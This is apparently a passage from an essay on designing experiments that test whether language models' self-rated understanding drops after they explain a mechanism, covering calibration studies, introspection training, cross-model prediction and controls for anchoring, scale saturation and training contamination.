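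In one version, the models also had a tool that supposedly reset their "internal processing state". It only returned a message that the reset was complete. After using it, the models lowered their distress ratings by 1.17 points on average. One of Claude's descriptions went from "frustrated" to "cautiously optimistic", though Claude was no closer to finishing the job. A neutral tool for checking the system's status had a smaller effect on every model, and none on Claude.

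The tool's description seems to have mattered most. When Szeider kept the description but made the tool's reply neutral, ratings fell by 1.29 points. Two of the four models still showed the effect when told that the language was cosmetic and that they should rate only their progress.

Some of the fall in ratings may be regression to the mean. Models were told to use the reset tool when they noticed strain, so they may have used it mostly when their ratings were unusually high. The neutral tool's description had no such instruction, so comparing the two tools does not fully rule this out. But ratings were also lower over the whole session when the reset tool was available, which regression would not explain. Szeider adds that the models may have accurately reported an internal state that the wording had changed. Either way, the ratings did not track how the task was going.

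A fall of 1.17 points on a 7-point scale is larger than most drops psychologists have found in people after an explanation. The explanation test also includes the suggestive instruction "Try to leave no gaps", which implies that there will be gaps. A researcher could keep the explanation fixed and vary the sentence before the second rating, for example by calling the lock simple in one version and notoriously hard to explain in another. If the ratings tracked that sentence rather than the grade, the drop would be weak evidence about understanding.

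Training data offers more direct evidence that models imitate how people express confidence. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, studied models whose training text is public. For each answer, they retrieved ten training texts similar to the question and answer, and ten similar to the request for a confidence score and the model's reply. They estimated which texts had more influence on the stated confidence.

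Texts about the subject had more influence than texts about expressing confidence in about 59% of comparisons for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, but in only 44% for the 13-billion-parameter version. Texts about expressing confidence therefore often influenced the larger model more, even when those texts had nothing to do with the question.

Any model has to learn from somewhere how to use a scale from 0 to 1, so this does not mean that the larger model was only imitating people. The results barely changed when the researchers left the model's stated confidence out of the calculation, so the method may reveal more about how a model handles the request than about why it answers 0.9 instead of 0.5.

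### Training a model to report its confidence faithfully

If ratings report a model's state poorly, training might improve them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) at Yale University and Google trained two 8-billion-parameter models for faithful calibration. A model is faithfully calibrated when its stated confidence matches how consistently it gives an answer. For example, a model that says the capital of Australia is Sydney in 19 of 20 attempts should report 95% confidence, even though the answer is wrong.

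During training, the model wrote a confidence score after each sentence, and the researchers rewarded scores that matched the agreement among its sampled answers. The model also predicted how faithful its scores were. The researchers gave extra reward for accurate predictions when the scores were more faithful than usual.

The table shows average faithfulness on ten sets of questions, where 1 is perfect.

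| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With credit for self-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

GPT-5 scored 0.61, even with a prompt designed to make it more faithful. The two small models kept their advantage on subjects far from the trivia they were trained on, including mathematics. Poor self-reports are therefore not inevitable in language models.

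However, a model could learn to give ratings that match its consistency without using any internal state. It might learn that it usually gives inconsistent answers to questions about minor novelists, which an outsider could also learn. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, use the term "causal bypass" for reports that rely on something correlated with the state they describe rather than on the state itself. They found that ordinary training on examples led to causal bypass. When they instead altered values inside the model and trained it to report the altered values, its reports became more accurate, particularly on unfamiliar data.

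A researcher could run the explanation test before and after this kind of training. If the first ratings moved closer to the real pass rate and the drop disappeared, poor reporting was probably part of what caused the original drop. The researcher would also need to check the grades again, because training can change more than the reports. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, for example, Llama's accuracy rose from 31% to 41%.

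### Asking one model to predict another

The most direct way to separate self-knowledge from general knowledge is to compare a model's reports about itself with a second model's reports about it. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a model introspects only if it can report on its own state better than another model with the same outside information, so accurate self-prediction alone is not enough.

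Results from such comparisons conflict. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behavior and a second to predict the first model's behavior. The first model predicted it better. But when *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and about each other, each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) likewise found no consistent advantage when models predicted whether their own answers were correct. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models and Claude Sonnet 4 read the same record of the models' past behavior, and Claude Sonnet 4 predicted the models' behavior better than they did (average correlations of 0.28 and 0.19).

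However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer helped others predict its behavior more than an explanation from a different model that gave the same answer. Explanations may therefore contain information specific to the model that wrote them, even if models are poor at using that information to make forecasts.

Even a clear advantage would need careful interpretation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the objection that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that each model is most similar to itself. The second model should therefore be as similar to the first as possible.

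For the explanation test, a researcher could take two related models, G and H, and run a pilot study to group mechanisms according to which model usually explains them correctly. G would then forecast whether its own new explanations will pass. The invented figures below show what G's average forecasts might look like.

| What G's forecasts depend on | Both usually pass | Only G usually passes | Only H usually passes | Neither usually passes |
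|---|---|---|---|---|
| G's own state | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Difficulty for models in general | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| A habit of sounding confident | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Easy and hard mechanisms are enough to show whether G rates itself out of habit, but only the two middle columns can distinguish self-knowledge from a sense of difficulty. Model H should also forecast G's success. If H also gives about 0.80 and 0.30, the forecasts can be made from something about the topics, and G could make them without special access to itself.

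After G has written its explanations, both models read them in fresh contexts and forecast the grades. Both prompts should attribute the explanations to the same unnamed author, so that ownership bias does not affect only G. If both models' forecasts are lower than before, and lowest for the same explanations, the drop came from faults that any reader could see. If G lowers its forecasts mainly for explanations that fail, and H does not, G may be using information that H lacks. If G lowers them equally for passes and failures, the drop more likely reflects a habit of caution.

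Model G might also just be better at judging explanations of locks. The researcher can check by having both models forecast the grades of H's explanations. Ashuach and colleagues found a case like this. One model's activations seemed to give it an advantage in predicting its own success across all the questions, but they were also better at predicting the other models' success. G's forecasts show that it has information about itself only if they are more accurate than H's for G's explanations but not for H's.

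## What could make the result misleading?

In the human studies, control groups rated the same items twice without explaining them, which showed how much of the drop in ratings was not caused by explaining. A test on a model needs more controls because the model was probably trained on descriptions of the experiment, may draft an explanation before it rates anything, and often gives nearly the same high rating to every question. Each of these problems would either create a false drop or hide a real one.

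### Knowing the expected result

Rozenblit and Keil published their experiments in 2002, and many articles have since described the procedure and the result. A leading model has almost certainly trained on some of this text. If a user asks it to rate its understanding of a zipper, explain the zipper and rate itself again, it could lower the second rating only because accounts of the experiment end that way. The same knowledge could also hide a drop, because those accounts say that people overrate themselves and the model might therefore start with a cautious rating that has little room to fall.

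Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, advises researchers to test models on items that were not in their training data. This stops a model from reciting a memorized explanation, but the sequence of rating, explaining and rating again is still recognizable. Asking for the second rating in a new conversation hides the sequence better, because that conversation then contains only one request for a rating.

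The grades can also help check whether a model is only reproducing the published result. If it is, its ratings should fall about equally after explanations that pass and those that fail, because it can reproduce the result without knowing which explanations are good. The researcher can also tell the model in some conversations that ratings usually fall after an explanation, and in others that they usually rise. If the second ratings move in whichever direction the model was told, a drop is weak evidence about its understanding. Finding the same difference between devices and capital cities as in people would not rule out imitation, because the published accounts describe that difference too.

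### Asking the same question twice

Asking for a rating twice can imply that the first one was wrong, which would lower the second rating even if the model's explanation had revealed no gaps. The studies described earlier suggest that this need not happen with models. Gemma overreacted to criticism but not to a neutral request to reconsider, and for most of the models in Barkan and colleagues' study, confidence did not fall when they repeatedly estimated their chances. The researcher can measure the effect of repetition on rated understanding by having the model rate a device twice and write nothing in between. Telling the model at the start that it will rate every device twice also helps.

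If the first rating is still visible, the model may repeat it or stay close to it, which would hide a drop. Gemma changed its answers much less often when it could see them, and a visible rating might have a similar effect. The simplest control is to leave the rating out. In their study of when models decline to answer, Kumaran and colleagues used a prompt that shows the model its earlier answer but no earlier rating.

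A researcher can measure how much the first rating affects the second by editing the conversation. Suppose the model rated its understanding of a lock 5, and the researcher changes this to 3 in some copies and 7 in others. If the second ratings average 4.2 in the copies showing a 3 and 5.4 in those showing a 7, a 4-point difference in the first rating has shifted the second by 1.2 points, or about 0.3 per point.

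Earlier text can also raise a model's confidence even when that text contains no rating. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) took solutions that Qwen3-32B had written for mathematics problems, cut the last 64 tokens from each, and had the model rate its confidence in the unfinished work. With only the problem in the context, the model chose the highest of ten confidence classes for 62.0% of the solutions. For the same solutions, this rose to 78.4% when an unrelated problem came earlier in the conversation, and to 90.4% after a long extract from Shakespeare.

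In one continuous conversation, the second rating always has more text before it than the first, so this effect could hide a drop in confidence. The researcher can compensate by putting an unrelated exchange, about as long as the explanation, before the first rating. Rodionov and colleagues measured confidence in only one model, but they found a related change in several others. With irrelevant text in the context, the models wrote reasoning traces up to 74% shorter for the same problems, and the traces that the team examined more closely contained less double-checking.

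### Drafting an explanation before the first rating

A model may draft the explanation in its reasoning trace before its first rating, much as the reasoning models that Moran and Whiting tested solved problems before saying whether they could solve them. This would hide some or all of the drop in its rating.

Turning off the reasoning trace is the best control, but not every model allows it. Before each problem, Kale instructed the model, "Do not solve it at all," and asked it only to reflect on its confidence. A model may solve the problem anyway, so the researcher should also check the trace. Moran and Whiting wrote a simple detector that looks for phrases announcing a solution, mathematical notation, signs of calculation, numbered steps and length. A version for mechanisms could look for names of parts and verbs such as "lifts" and "pushes".

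Traces that contain drafts are still useful. If first ratings made after a draft are lower than those made without one, and predict the grades better, then drafting has the effect the researcher expected from explaining.

### Ratings at the top of the scale

Rodionov and colleagues also had Qwen3-32B rate its unfinished solutions from 0 to 99, and it typically chose 98 or 99. Even when the context contained only the problem, it rated 85.9% of the solutions 99. Instead of comparing average ratings, the researchers therefore counted how often it chose the maximum. A model that rates this way could become noticeably less sure but lower its rating by only one point, which most analyses would miss.

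Crowding at the top of the scale can also create a false drop. Suppose a model's ratings would rise by one point after half of its explanations and fall by one point after the other half. If every rating starts at 7, the ratings cannot rise, so the average falls by half a point.

Small models' confidence ratings can crowd near the top of the scale. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven small models 524 trivia questions, and on average 91.7% of their confidence ratings were 95 or higher. Two models never gave a rating below 50. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found less severe crowding in six larger models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still gave 100% confidence for 68% of its answers, and only 79% of those answers were right.

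Dai and Wang compared five scale lengths and found that 0 to 20 worked best and 0 to 5 worst, with GPT-5.2's M-ratio at 0.95 and 0.84 respectively. The usual scale of understanding has seven values, only one more than the worst of these, so a researcher should repeat the test with ratings from 0 to 20. An even shorter scale may not capture any differences in confidence. In *LiteSearch-VL* (2026), a model judged whether answers matched a reference and rated its confidence as 0, 1 or 2. It chose 2 in all 14,400 judgments, although most of these comparisons were easy.

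Named classes such as "likely" and "almost certain" sometimes work better than numbers. Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 to more than 98% of its answers on one test, but Kumaran could still analyze its choices among ten named classes. In Cacioli's study, however, five of the seven models answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly when they had to use the same kind of scale, though models had scored 59% to 76% with numerical ratings. The instructions came before the question and asked the models to classify "the answer above", which probably confused them. Asking for the rating in a separate message, after the answer, should avoid this.

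Token probabilities, where available, can show a change that the model's rating alone does not. Suppose a model gives 7 a probability of 0.9 and 6 a probability of 0.1 before explaining. Afterwards, it gives 7 a probability of 0.6, 6 a probability of 0.3 and 5 a probability of 0.1. The most likely rating is 7 both times, but the average rating has fallen from 6.9 to 6.5.

Token probabilities are less useful as a measure of confidence after a full reasoning trace. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way around this for a version of Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers cut off each trace at 90% of its length and asked for the answer at that point. This gave a more graded measure, and accuracy did not differ significantly from accuracy with the full trace.

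A researcher can also offer the model a way to decline to answer. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested models on images obscured by fog or murky water. In the worst conditions, one small model was right about half the time, no better than chance on that task, yet its stated confidence was 0.98 or higher. Some models that remained confident began declining to answer when the prompt gave them the option of citing poor visibility. For some of these models, a plain "I don't know" option worked much less well. In the explanation test, the equivalent would be an option to withdraw the explanation because a causal step is missing.

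Before analyzing any drop in the ratings, the researcher should check that they vary enough to be useful. Cacioli rejects a set of ratings if it contains fewer than three different values, or if more than 95% of the ratings fall on the same side of the midpoint. A model whose ratings fail this check may still have the relevant information, because the models' average confidence in Cacioli's data tended to be lower on harder questions.

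### Familiar devices

A test that uses only familiar devices could hide an illusion, and one that uses only obscure devices could exaggerate it. A pilot study can identify moderately familiar devices.

Moran and Whiting kept only the questions that divided the models, meaning that between 10% and 90% of models succeeded and between 10% and 90% expected to succeed. A researcher could apply the same limits to a model's pass rate on each device in the pilot study. Choosing devices by pass rate instead of first rating also avoids the regression to the mean described earlier.

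The researcher could do better still by varying the difficulty of one mechanism, as the murky-water study varied the visibility of one image. For example, they could ask about a lock with one pair of pins, one with five pairs, and one that opens with either of two different keys. The device's name and purpose hardly change, so a drop that grows from one lock to the next more likely comes from the mechanism.

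### Modest and confident styles

Research on post-training suggests that it more often hides a real drop in ratings than creates a false one, though it could create one by teaching a model to sound modest after a long answer. Steyvers and Peters point out that people tend to dislike responses that express uncertainty, so training on their preferences discourages such responses. Moran and Whiting add that when training rewards only correct answers, a model is penalized no more for a confident mistake than for admitting ignorance. Both kinds of training would tend to keep ratings high.

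But not every model has a confident style. In *EarthRecord*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had twelve models analyze decades of satellite data and state their confidence in each answer.

| Model | Answers that were right | Runs with confidence of 0.9 or more | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.8% | 1.9% | 0.79 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.0% | 45.4% | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.8% | 89.1% | 0.67 |

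Claude was the most accurate of the three and almost never claimed to be 90% sure. The difference could come from post-training, but the study did not test this. Such styles seem fairly stable, since Moran and Whiting found that models that expressed more confidence than others on one test tended to do so on other tests.

A consistently modest or confident style does not affect the drop in ratings, because it shifts both ratings. Style distorts the result only if the model becomes more modest after writing at length. To test for this, the researcher can have the model write an equally long text that does not explain the mechanism. Lin also recommends comparing models with and without post-training, but this can be difficult. Cacioli abandoned a planned comparison because the model without post-training did not state any confidence.

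The model might lower its rating because its explanation contains hedges such as "roughly" or "I believe". The researcher can remove the hedges from a copy of the explanation and ask for the rating again. But hedges can carry real information. Moran and Whiting built a simple classifier that took as input each question and the reasoning a model wrote while judging whether it could answer, and counted words such as "maybe" and "stuck". On three of six tests, the classifier predicted success better than the model's own judgments. If hedged explanations fail more often, a model that rates them lower is using good evidence.

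### The case against treating models as human subjects

Lin's paper argues against using language models to replace people in psychological research. It describes six fallacies:

- treating token prediction as human intelligence
- assuming that a model responds like an average person
- treating a match between models' and people's responses as an explanation of human thought
- attributing human mental states to models
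- treating social identities as fixed sets of traits that a model can imitate
- using models as a primary way to learn about the human mind

The most important problem here is that a model's ratings could fall by as much as people's for an unrelated reason, just as digital and mechanical clocks both tell the time but work differently. Lin argues that psychological tests assume certain mental processes in whoever takes them. A 7-point scale of understanding may measure a feeling in people and something else in a model. Small changes in wording also affect models in ways they do not affect people. In one study Lin cites, telling models to think step by step improved their reasoning, but telling people the same thing did not.

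Some of Lin's supporting claims look less plausible now, such as the claim that models cannot truly replicate mathematical reasoning without lived experience. But the argument about mechanisms does not depend on how capable models are.

One reply is that a behavioral test can be informative even if the model doesn't work the way a person does. Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, accept that a model's responses are the statistical outcome of computation, and use a psychological experiment only to find patterns in them. Steyvers and Peters describe similar research on rats, which waited longer for a reward when they were more likely to have chosen correctly. Researchers treat this waiting as a sign of confidence without having to assume that rats think about confidence as people do. Liu and colleagues add that formal comparisons with people could help show whether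 models only imitate the surface of metacognition.

This reply works if the conclusion is limited to the model's behavior. The researcher can use the grades to check whether a model's forecasts became more accurate after it explained the device, but not whether the model realized that it did not understand the device. Lin proposes that, in such tests, a model's responses should change with relevant details of the task and not with irrelevant ones. The controls for wording, labels and earlier text test for this.

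A model's repeated responses are not equivalent to responses from a group of people. Choi and colleagues gave four models 40 student characters each, varying in name, gender and nationality. Each character read four everyday dilemmas, such as whether to pay or contest a traffic fine, and chose between two options. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dilemma, all 40 characters made the same choice. The characters clearly could not be treated as 40 independent participants, although all four models are now old and the researchers had turned off random sampling, which made agreement more likely.

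Treating repeated samples as separate participants makes any result look more certain than it is, although it does not in itself create or hide a drop in self-rated understanding. Starting a new conversation each time prevents one response from influencing the next, but all the responses still come from the same model.

### Five conditions

One experiment can include most of these controls. In every condition, the model rates its understanding of a device, does a task, and then rates its understanding of the same device again.

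- **Causal explanation:** the model explains how the device works.
- **Unrelated device:** the model explains a different device, chosen at random. In people, this lowered ratings at least as much.
- **Appearance:** the model describes the shape, color and materials of the device at about the same length as an explanation, without saying how it works.
- **No writing:** the model gives its second rating straight away.
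- **Invented device:** the model explains a device that the researcher has made up.

The prompt for an invented device has to describe its parts but not how they work together. For example, it could say that marbles roll one at a time into a tray at one end of a seesaw, and that a weight at the other end, equally far from the pivot, is heavier than one marble but lighter than two. The tray spills its contents when it reaches the bottom. The prompt would then ask how this releases marbles in pairs. The answer is that it takes two marbles to lift the weight, so the tray sinks when the second one arrives, spills both and rises again.

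A real test would need more complicated devices, since a leading model would probably solve this one easily. The prompts for real devices should list the parts too, to keep the comparison fair. Invented devices may still resemble something in the training data (this one works much like a type of rain gauge), so the researcher should use many of them.

The table shows what each hypothesis predicts if it is the only cause of any change.

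| Hypothesis | Causal explanation | Unrelated device | Appearance | No writing | Invented device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation reveals gaps in knowledge of that device | Drop when it fails | No drop | No drop | No drop | Drop when it fails |
| A failed explanation lowers confidence in general | Drop when it fails | Drop when it fails | No drop | No drop | Drop when it fails |
| The repeated question implies doubt | Drop | Same drop | Same drop | Same drop | Same drop |
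| The model becomes modest after writing at length | Drop, whatever the grade | Same drop | Same drop | No drop | Same drop |
| The model reproduces the published result | Drop, whatever the grade | Little or no drop | No drop | No drop | Drop, whatever the grade |
| The real devices are too easy | No drop | No drop | No drop | No drop | Drop when it fails |

In the first row, ratings may also rise when an explanation passes, so the average could stay the same even if the hypothesis is right. The fifth row's prediction for an unrelated device is less certain because the model may also have read about the human experiments with unrelated explanations.

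Several causes will probably operate at once, and comparing the conditions can separate them. Suppose the model's ratings for the lock drop by 0.6 after it writes a causal explanation, 0.3 after it describes the lock's appearance and 0.2 when it writes nothing. Then repeating the question accounts for about 0.2 of the drop, writing at length for another 0.1, and explaining a mechanism for the remaining 0.3. If the ratings also drop by 0.6 after the model explains an unrelated device, that last 0.3 isn't specific to explaining the lock.

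The researcher should run every condition twice, once in continuous conversations and once with the first rating hidden. A larger drop with the rating hidden would suggest that anchoring had concealed part of the drop in the continuous conversations. Comparing the same explanation under different authors' names, as described earlier, would show whether ownership bias had also concealed some of it.

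### Analyzing the results by device and by model

For each model, the researcher should average the repeated ratings of each device within each condition before calculating that device's drop. The main result is the difference between a device's drop after a causal explanation and its drop after no writing. Working device by device prevents a device with many samples from dominating the average, and shows whether the result depends on one or two unusual devices.

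The margin of error should also depend mainly on the number of devices. Suppose a researcher has 20 devices and 50 pairs of ratings for each, and finds an average drop of 0.3. The true drop varies between devices with a standard deviation of 0.8, and individual drops for the same device vary with a standard deviation of 1. An analysis that treats the 1,000 pairs as independent gives a margin of error of about 0.08:

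2 × √((0.8² + 1²) / 1,000) = 0.08

But the researcher sampled only 20 devices, so the margin should be about 0.36:

2 × √(0.8² / 20 + 1² / 1,000) = 0.36

The first calculation makes the drop look certain, while the second shows that the average drop for devices of this kind could be zero. Taking 500 pairs per device would barely change the second result, but testing 100 devices would reduce the margin to about 0.16.

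The second ratings could appear to separate good explanations from bad ones by chance. To check this, the researcher can shuffle the grades many times among explanations of the same device. If the ratings separate passes from failures no better with the real grades than with most of the shuffled ones, the apparent link could be chance. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) uses this kind of shuffling to check measures of confidence. Shuffling within each device matters because otherwise a model that only gives higher ratings for easy devices could appear to distinguish its good explanations from its bad ones.

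The researcher should report each model's results separately before any overall average, because a drop of 0.6 in one model and a rise of 0.6 in another would average zero, which describes neither. Testing 20 models is also not equivalent to testing 20 independent people. Moran and Whiting found that models from different developers largely agree about which factual questions are hard, and several versions of one developer's model are likely to be even more alike. A claim about language models in general therefore needs the same pattern in models from several developers. Lin warns that developers may change a model without changing its version name, so the researcher should run all the conditions for a model in random order over the same period.
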